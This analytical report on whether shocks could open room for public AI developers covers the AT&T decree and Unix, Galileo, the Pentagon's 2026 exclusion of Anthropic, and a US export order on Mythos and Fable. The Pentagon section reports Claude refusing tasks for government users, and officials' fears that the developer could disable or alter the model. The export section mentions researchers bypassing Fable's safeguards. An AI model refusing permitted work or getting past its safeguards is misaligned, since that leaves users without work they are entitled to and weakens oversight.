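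Patents attract fewer citations as they age, so comparing Bell's patents alone before and after the decree would have been misleading. Watzinger and colleagues therefore matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners that came out in the same year, belonged to the same technical class and had received the same number of citations before 1949. They compared the two groups in 1949–54 and 1955–60. The later period starts a year before the decree because AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954, so companies could already anticipate it.

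| Citations by other companies, per 100 patents per year | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 17.9 | 13.5 | −4.4 |
| Matched patents | 18.3 | 11.9 | −6.4 |

Citations fell in both groups, but the fall was smaller for the Bell patents by 2.0 citations per 100 patents per year. This difference is a 17% increase over the estimated 11.5 citations they would have received without the decree. The method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and they did follow closely matching trends from 1949 to 1954. Citations from four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents under other agreements showed no increase, so a sudden general interest in Bell's technology is an unlikely explanation.

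Citations from young companies and individual inventors with few patents rose the most, by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. Citations from former Bell employees and their collaborators fell, so they did not drive the increase. Watzinger and colleagues value the additional inventions at $5.7 billion, an upper limit because it assumes that none of them would have existed without the free licences. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the published version, gives a limit of $5.8 billion.

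Almost none of the increase came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Rival manufacturers could now use Bell's patents, but AT&T's operating companies remained the main buyers of telephone equipment and refused to connect telephones that Western Electric hadn't made. Outside telecommunications, AT&T did not control the customers, and newcomers could sell what they invented. The published article, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), supports the same conclusion.

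The evidence for a longer-lasting effect is less convincing. In the working paper, the number of new patents rose by about 25% more in technical fields where Bell had to license a patent than in similar fields where it didn't, and the gap kept growing after Bell's patents expired. But the gap began to widen in 1953, before AT&T offered compulsory licensing. Some of these fields may have been about to grow quickly anyway, as electronics was.

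AT&T suffered little. Its shares rose by about 11% relative to those of other large companies in early 1954, when settlement talks began. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, and it produced only slightly fewer patents than Watzinger and colleagues would have expected without the decree. But it moved more of its research into telecommunications, the only business still open to AT&T. A restriction can therefore redirect a dominant firm's research without shrinking the firm.

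#### How Unix reached universities

The patent study mostly shows knowledge moving from one large company to smaller companies. Unix is a better example of knowledge moving to universities. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie of Bell Labs created Unix, an operating system (the basic software that manages a computer), in 1969. Under the decree, AT&T couldn't sell it as a computer product. *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars* (Salus, 2015) notes that Unix officially counted as a telecommunications support tool, since the decree allowed experiments for the telephone business.

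Academics began to ask for copies, particularly after Thompson and Ritchie described the system in a journal in 1974. In his memoir *UNIX*, Cole, an engineer who used the system as a student in the 1970s, recalls that a university paid $150 for the tape and received the full source code. He believes that the decree obliged AT&T to license Unix to anyone who asked, but he calls this his "non-legal" reading. The ban on other businesses is enough to explain AT&T's generosity, since it gave up few sales by charging universities so little.

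AT&T provided no support for Unix, because it did not want a court to think it had entered the computer business. Digital Equipment, which made most Unix users' computers, preferred to sell its own software. Users therefore had to help one another, and they exchanged corrections, started a newsletter and met to discuss improvements. Universities passed code to any institution that could show it had signed the licence. Teachers, many of whom had previously used simplified operating systems written for the classroom, could now show students how a real one worked.

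Universities also had the machines they needed. Cole puts the 1977 price of a small computer that could run Unix at $50,000 to $150,000, while large scientific and business systems started at about $500,000. That was a major purchase, but a department could make it without building a new institution or asking a government for a special programme.

The University of California, Berkeley, went furthest in developing Unix. Thompson taught there on leave from Bell Labs in the mid-1970s, and students and staff continued to develop the system after he left. According to Bell Labs' *Sharing UNIX with the rest of the world* (2002), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA then paid a Berkeley group to support a version for its contractors. The group's releases also helped spread the communication protocols that became the basis of the internet. A public university, using public money, had taken a private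 laboratory's system in a direction its owner had not planned.

But Berkeley remained legally exposed. By the 1980s more than two dozen companies, including AT&T, were selling versions of Unix. In 1992 AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued over the Berkeley version, and the case slowed work on it for nearly two years. The settlement in January 1994 required Berkeley to remove three of 18,000 files. Salus argues that the delay helped Linux, a newer system that volunteers had written without AT&T's code. A public project that builds on a company's work needs a secure legal right to use it, even if the company shows no interest in enforcing its own rights at the time.

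#### What the AT&T case means for AI

The AT&T case gives the damage premise almost no support, because AT&T kept growing. It suggests that damage in the ordinary sense may not be necessary if a government can force a firm to share what it knows. Support for the destination premise is mixed, because small companies gained most from the patents, while universities were early and important users of Unix. Unix strongly supports the capacity premise. It also supports the path premise for a time, since academic users shared and modified the code in ways that commercial suppliers did not, but companies later turned much of that work into competing products.

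The decree released knowledge, which many people can use at once. Most of the AI shocks described above would release staff, customers or computing power, which only one organization can have at a time. The nearest equivalent to the decree would be an order for frontier firms to publish their weights or license their training methods. University researchers could study and adapt the weights and methods, but they couldn't train the next frontier model on a computer their department could buy.

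The information would also become outdated sooner. In 1956 Bell's licensed patents had more than seven years left on average. Schneier and Sanders estimate that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one replaces it. A single release of weights would therefore help public developers only briefly, unless they could continue the work or the order also covered later models.

The failure in telecommunications is perhaps the most relevant result for AI. Competitors had free access to the dominant firm's technology but could not succeed while that firm controlled the customers. Google and Microsoft sell AI through office software, search engines and cloud services that many organisations already use. A public developer with a comparable model would still have to persuade those organisations to switch, or persuade governments to buy it.

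### Europe's Galileo satellites

When Europe began developing Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, it depended on a foreign supplier, and no one had been ordered to share technology. In the 1990s, European users relied mainly on the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US Department of Defense operated. Until May 2000, the department deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. European users had no vote on such decisions and no equivalent system of their own.

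The European Commission proposed a European role in satellite navigation in 1994, and in 1999 the EU's member governments approved the first phase of Galileo. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) lists three motives: political independence, expected economic benefits and the wish to build the most advanced system available. A November 2000 plan set the total cost at €3.3 billion and scheduled commercial service to start in 2008. Private investors were to help pay for the satellites and recover their money by running the system, and the Commission expected to need no further public subsidies from 2007.

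Talks with Galileo's private investors stalled in early 2007. The European Court of Auditors found that public officials had prepared the partnership poorly and asked negotiators to reach an unrealistic deal. It is also hard to charge for a navigation signal when GPS is free. European governments redirected the programme that autumn and later paid for the satellites with public money, so the private sector's withdrawal left Galileo more public than its planners had intended.

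The delay had other causes too. No organisation had clear control of the programme, and the Commission did not provide strong leadership. Member states defended their own industries and held up decisions, and the resulting compromises added to the cost. By the end of 2008, when the system should have been in service, no operational satellites were in orbit. The estimated cost of development and testing had risen from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion. Any AI consortium that divides work among national laboratories would also be tempted to distribute contracts fairly rather than efficiently.

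Galileo's first services began in December 2016, 17 years after the 1999 decision and eight years later than planned. French state auditors had put the total cost at $14.2 billion, against an original budget of $5 billion, according to GPS Daily's *European Satellite Project Over Budget 13 Years Late*. They expected the complete system in 2021. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* reports that they blamed both technical setbacks and poor management. Totals for the programme are hard to compare because they cover different periods and parts of it. Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder* gives a later figure from the European Court of Auditors of about €18 billion for Galileo and the Copernicus Earth-observation programme together. By then the Court's main complaint was that the EU had not done enough to get people and businesses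 to use what it had built.

Galileo gives some support to the destination premise, since political concern about dependence led to public funding for a public system. It also supports the capacity premise, although the capacity took a long time to build. The damage premise hardly applies, because GPS kept working and improving throughout. Europe acted because of what the United States could do, not because of a sudden loss. A government may similarly start a public AI programme after a warning and keep funding it for years, even if the frontier firms remain as strong as ever.

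Galileo mostly counts against the path premise. It is under civilian control and offers some services that GPS doesn't, but it uses the same basic method, satellites that broadcast timing signals. Its planners wanted an independent equivalent of GPS, and a government that wanted an independent equivalent of ChatGPT would have similar reasons to copy the frontier firms' approach.

Galileo was still useful when it did in 2016 what its designers had planned in 1999, because the need for it changed slowly. In AI, if frontier training compute continued to grow fivefold a year, a project delayed by five years would face competitors using about 3,000 times as much computation as at the start of the delay. AI development also costs far more. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone, more than three times the French auditors' estimate of Galileo's total cost.

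Satellite navigation is also much easier to share than an AI service. Once the satellites are in orbit, another million people can use the signal at no extra cost to the operator, and a phone can combine Galileo with GPS to get a better position. If a cut-off sent millions of new users to a public AI service in a week, the service's running costs would rise at once, long before a government could approve a larger budget.

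## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic's Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that ruled out two military uses of Claude, and the Pentagon objected to a private company having that control over AI it used. European governments had a similar concern when they built Galileo, because another government controlled the satellite navigation system they relied on. Two federal courts have since reviewed the exclusion under different laws and reached opposite results.

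### The demand for "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, reconstructs what followed, largely from the two sides' emails. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its ordinary customers, such as permission to conduct offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control.

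In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

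On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence. Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second as indispensable. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

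The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, which in Lin's view went further than any statute allowed. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Negotiations were still going on 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

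### The case for each side

The Pentagon's case rests on who controls a tool in wartime. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic's negotiators had expected the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two limits. The concern had grown after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

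Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, puts the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about a system they depend on. There is also a democratic argument for leaving these decisions to the government, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not Anthropic's directors.

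Anthropic replied that it had no such control, because once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The two limits existed only as contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation abroad. The government offered no evidence to contradict the technical claims, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

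Much of this disagreement depends on whether the concern is the current model or future ones. Anthropic can't change the copy of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it trains every replacement. A military that wants the most capable models has to accept a new one every few months, and the developer decides during training what that model will refuse to do. Anthropic's evidence is much stronger against the fear of sudden sabotage than against the worry about future versions.

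### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and each has its own route to court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Anthropic therefore filed two challenges on 9 March.

The older law, known as section 3252, concerns the Pentagon's national security systems. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows the head of an agency to exclude a supplier whose products present a supply chain risk. The agency must consider less intrusive measures. It must also normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but it can act immediately in urgent cases. An excluded company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

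| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product, which the judges read differently |
| First ruling | 26 March: court suspends the designation | 8 April: court leaves the designation in force |
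| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |

Lin's August ruling also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated its right to free speech. The restrictions on Claude had been in place for two years, but Pentagon officials first called them a security risk after the dispute reached the press. Michael's friendly email of 4 March, sent two days after his memorandum had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, was further evidence that the stated security concern was a pretext. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

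#### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports their central argument, that "manipulate" in the 2018 Act covers anyone who shapes a product so that it denies the user some function. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges concluded that Anthropic meets it because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. They considered the absence of a remote off switch irrelevant because the Pentagon would need new versions and could not use systems "trapped in amber".

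The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin had examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found it harmless. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

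Katsas and Rao also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. They held that Hegseth could exclude the company entirely, without first considering every contractor's possible uses of Claude to find a milder measure. They said any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's evidence, responded to it and lost. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

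Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Act lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson read it as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a narrower threat.

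The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since the definitions differ and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, but they can't easily both be right about the motive. Lin concluded from officials' behavior that they wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority looked at what Anthropic had refused to sign. Hegseth's public statement, which attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology at length, supports Lin's conclusion. But the Pentagon had demanded the same contract term in private for months, so Anthropic would quite possibly have lost the work even if Amodei had said nothing in public.

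On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work but can use it for everything else, as was the case when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the situation after the April order.

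### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

The Pentagon's own contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. It was capped at $200 million, or $100 million a year. Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers for the twelve months after September 2026 were about $70.7 billion, around 700 times as much.

Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened far more, because many large companies do some business with the military. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company asking whether they could safely keep working with it. The revenue figures are forecasts from the party that had to prove harm, though the government did not rebut them.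 Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said the designation had already cost it billions. The evidence before Lin supports a weaker claim, since it described what would happen if she lifted her injunction.

Government lawyers argued that Anthropic had not suffered much because its valuation had risen since March and agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. Lin answered that the company was doing well because her injunction had protected it. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Clearinghouse's online case history, reports that the Pentagon did cancel its contracts with Anthropic, so the direct loss is uncertain.

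That explains why the contractor ban did little lasting harm, but no court suspended the designation under the 2018 Act, so Anthropic remained shut out of defence work from March onwards. It still filed to go public in October, a month after losing in the D.C. Circuit, and in November it completed its share sale to investors who knew about the exclusion. Losing one very large customer therefore did not do the kind of damage that the damage premise requires. A ban that also reached every military contractor might have, but a judge stopped it.

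Anthropic may even have gained from the exclusion. In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, a Guardian essay written days after Trump's order, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that a reputation for principle has market value and could well be worth more than the lost contracts. The rise in Anthropic's valuation is consistent with this, but demand for AI was growing so fast in 2026 that the valuation might have risen as much without the dispute.

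The harm was clearer for contractors that had built products on Claude. Their trade associations told Lin's court that customers had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that member companies had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. One of those associations, CCIA, expects the uncertainty to continue. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA objects that the appeals court has widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk. Contractors now have a good reason to avoid depending on any single model, but they can do that by supporting two commercial models, which is easier than switching to a public one.

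### Where the government's work went

OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems within hours of Trump's order. Sanders and Schneier estimate that the work could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Pentagon had already signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

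Civilian agencies also moved quickly. The State Department, where staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, put an older OpenAI model into its internal chatbot. A business partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Judge Lin's order describes about a dozen agencies blocking or removing Claude and mentions no public or university model replacing it. This is only weak evidence that none did, because the judge had no particular reason to list replacements. But all the known switches were to companies' models, mostly those of one of Anthropic's closest rivals.

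The Pentagon had one alternative that did not need an AI company as a supplier, which was to use open-weight models. According to Sanders and Schneier, it had already deployed dozens of them. No developer can add new restrictions to the Pentagon's copies, and the licences often permit government use without special terms, so these models meet the demand for "any lawful use" better than a contract with OpenAI does. But the Pentagon had adopted them before the dispute, and running a company's open weights on government machines would move development to a public body only if government staff trained the models further.

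#### What interchangeable models imply

Sanders and Schneier argue that the switch was easy because the leading models have become nearly interchangeable. When people compare answers from different companies' best models, they prefer the top company's answer to that of the second, third or even tenth company about six times in ten. If the models were identical, they would prefer it five times in ten. A customer who loses access to the best model therefore gives up little by switching to the next one.

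Such comparisons mostly reflect how people rate ordinary answers, and they may miss differences that matter in long or specialised tasks. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Officials' behaviour in April is stronger evidence against the argument. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaborating on it. According to press reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to deploy it, although the president had told agencies never to use Anthropic again. The government evidently did not regard other companies' models as good substitutes for this purpose.

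Both possibilities weaken the destination premise. If the leading models are interchangeable, an excluded firm's customers can easily switch to a rival and have no reason to wait for a public alternative. If one firm is well ahead, customers will tolerate a lot to keep using its model. A public model benefits from interchangeability only if it is close enough in quality to be one of the options. That may be possible, since even the tenth company's model wins four times in ten in the comparison figures, and many office tasks don't need the best model.

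A public developer would also need security clearance to do the work. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, three times the 180 days that the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. A university whose vetting took as long would have missed the deadline even if it had applied on the day of the designation. Rivals that already had approval could start at once, and so could a public laboratory that had been vetted before the designation.

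Even 5% of a $200 million contract would have made a large difference to such a laboratory. That $10 million would have paid for about eight final training runs of the 9-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, or probably one or two models once experiments and staff are included.

### Could the government build its own models?

The dispute gives the US government a reason to train its own models. If a developer's choices during training are a security risk, as the D.C. Circuit majority accepted, then replacing Anthropic with OpenAI only changes whose choices the Pentagon depends on. OpenAI has promised more about permitted uses than Anthropic did, but it will still decide how to train its next model. Altman also said OpenAI would uphold the safety principles officials had just attacked Anthropic for, and Sanders and Schneier find it unclear how that could work. A government that wanted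 to remove the risk completely would have to do the training itself, or at least post-train open weights.

So far the Pentagon has preferred to buy AI models rather than build them. Hegseth's January instruction concerned the terms of contracts with suppliers, and when he announced the designation he promised a transition to "a better and more patriotic service". The threat to use the Defense Production Act is perhaps more revealing, because using the Act would have given the government a frontier model on its own terms without the cost of training one. A state that can compel a company to supply its model, or exclude the company and buy from a competitor, has less need for a public laboratory than a small country with no frontier firms.

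A model built by the Pentagon would be public only in the sense that any ministry's internal model is, and its purpose would be to avoid a supplier's limits on surveillance and weapons. Other public developers might want to keep such limits. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 Act, a university that trained its model to refuse certain military tasks could, like Anthropic, be a supply chain risk, because the law applies to "any person" and good motives are no defence. The university would lose little if it had no defence contracts, but a project that relied on Pentagon funding would have to think carefully about what it trained its model to refuse.

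Sanders and Schneier regard Anthropic's stand as "primarily posturing", since the company had accepted defence money and had worked since 2024 with Palantir, which sells surveillance software. This is somewhat unfair, because Amodei had given the Pentagon the same reasons in private emails before the dispute became public. But their main point does not depend on his sincerity. The Pentagon was trying to get the most useful weapons and Anthropic was trying to win customers' trust, and neither has a duty to decide for the public how much surveillance Americans should accept. Sanders and Schneier want Congress to restrict the military uses that the public opposes and to strengthen the legal protection of companies that sell to the government. Those laws would constrain both the Pentagon and Anthropic, but the same few companies would still build the models.

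## The June 2026 export order and Europe's response

Just over three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the company's two most capable models. Unlike the Pentagon's decision to give up its own supplier, this order took a supplier away from others, including allied governments.

### The letter of 12 June

From April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos models only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use, had been publicly available for only a few days when the order arrived, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit.

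On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the American law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic had to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of Mythos or Fable, including giving a foreign person access to them. The rule covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer, another law firm.

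Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreigners from Americans. The letter also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a German engineer working in California, and blocking connections from abroad would have missed them. The company therefore switched both models off for every customer. It has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' citizenship and nationality. If the department issued a similar order now, Anthropic might be able to cut off only foreigners, and American customers would have less reason to complain.

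The department acted after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The method gave users access to Mythos's ability to find unknown flaws and write code that exploits them. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, cites reports that the company was Amazon. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and rents it chips, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes a purely commercial motive for the warning unlikely.

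Anthropic replied that the method worked only in narrow cases and that nobody had found a general one. It said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Both sides may have been right, since a narrow method can be enough for a skilled attacker, and no developer has shown that its safeguards are impossible to bypass.

#### The legal grounds

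Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

The department had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model. Its controls had mostly concerned chips and other hardware. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, extended them to model weights. In his letter, Lutnick treated the model itself as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name any item that required Mythos or Fable.

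The treatment of remote access was also new. Customers use Mythos and Fable over the internet and never receive the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

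The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to all foreigners, including Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but describes extending the requirement to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, as "without precedent".

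Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated instead. The department lifted the controls before any court had ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps.

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
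| 26 June | Back for selected American organisations | Still off |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Licence requirement ends |
| 1 July | Still available only to organisations that Anthropic selects | Back worldwide |

On 26 June he exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. These partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models. A commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), dates Fable's worldwide return to 1 July, 19 days after the letter. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again whenever it sees fit.

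EU bodies were slower to benefit. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the order blocked this days later, possibly before the EU had a working service. On 1 July a European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing. EU bodies therefore did not have Mythos when the controls ended. Lifting the controls did not give them access, because they also needed Anthropic to extend the programme, which it had said it would do for another 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

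### Where the cut-off users went

Most customers had little to replace, because Fable was days old and only selected organisations had ever used Mythos. The letter did not cover Anthropic's older models, so the easiest short-term option for users who lost access was to go back to an earlier Claude model.

Some customers did suffer. Legion told the court that losing access for its Canadian teams had significantly affected its business. Legion had reason to emphasize the harm because it was seeking a court order, but the claim is plausible, since the company had built its product on the best model available.

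The European Commission is the clearest example of a user with another supplier. Regnier said that the Commission had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber while the talks about Mythos continued, but he did not say that it had adopted the model because of the order. GPT-5.5-Cyber is made by OpenAI, which, like the developer of Mythos, is an American company.

This gave it little protection from the American government. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, only to a small group of partners. Within two weeks of the order, officials had restricted new models from two of the three leading American developers. OpenAI still had a suitable product ready, while a public developer would have had to build one. The gap between public models and frontier models matters a great deal when the task is finding software flaws before an attacker does.

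Chinese open-weight models offered a different kind of protection, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, predicted that users might find them "an attractive back-up" for some applications. He also thought that no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider.

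Commercial AI developers outside the United States and China stood to gain from the crisis. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call". Cohere's head of government affairs said governments would work with American companies where they could and "build around what we can't". Both statements came from a company seeking customers, and neither shows that customers switched to it. The evidence that customers switched to Mistral is also indirect. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reports that in December Mistral joined Airbus, BMW and other large companies in a pledge to speed up AI development in Europe.

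Axios, BetaKit and Chatham House describe many reactions to the order but give no usage figures and mention no customer moving to a public model such as Apertus. Small moves could still have happened, since reporters would have had little reason to notice them. Nineteen days is also too short for most large organisations to approve a new supplier. Any lasting effect is more likely to appear in later contracts, as buyers add a second supplier or insist on models they can run themselves. The research firm Gartner gave them a reason to do so by warning that governments would probably intervene again.

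#### The offer to trusted partners

Governments could also negotiate for better access to American models, which was cheaper than building their own. At the G7 summit in France, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. In late June, within two weeks of the order, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains and critical minerals.

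A place on a trusted list would restore access without the expense of a public laboratory, so it could weaken political support for building one. CEPA objects that Washington could grant or revoke a place at will. The events of June support that objection, since Canada had received Mythos earlier in the month and lost it along with everyone else. Two days after the order, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney drew a more modest lesson: "It is never a good idea to have one option." A government could follow that advice by signing contracts with two companies.

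### Europe's plans for its own computing power

In early June 2026, before Lutnick's letter, the European Commission announced a "tech sovereignty" package to reduce the EU's dependence on American technology. The package covered cloud services, chips and AI, and aimed to expand data centres and semiconductor production in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, told reporters that Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies" on any single company or country.

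In a report presented to the European Parliament in June, the Commission warned that businesses and public authorities would continue to rely on American AI providers. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, and Europe does not make many of the components that data centres need. BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes these findings and the largest European commitment that followed.

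#### The gigafactory call

On 30 July the Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres for training large models. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. The EU and its member states would provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reported the same day that only about €1 billion was firmly committed.

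The two figures probably describe different parts of the same budget. *Digitale Souveränität*, a report by the German news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, gives the maximum EU grant for each project. The EU would pay the grants in two phases, with higher amounts for larger projects.

| | Up to four smaller projects | Up to three larger projects | Total EU money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, per project | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
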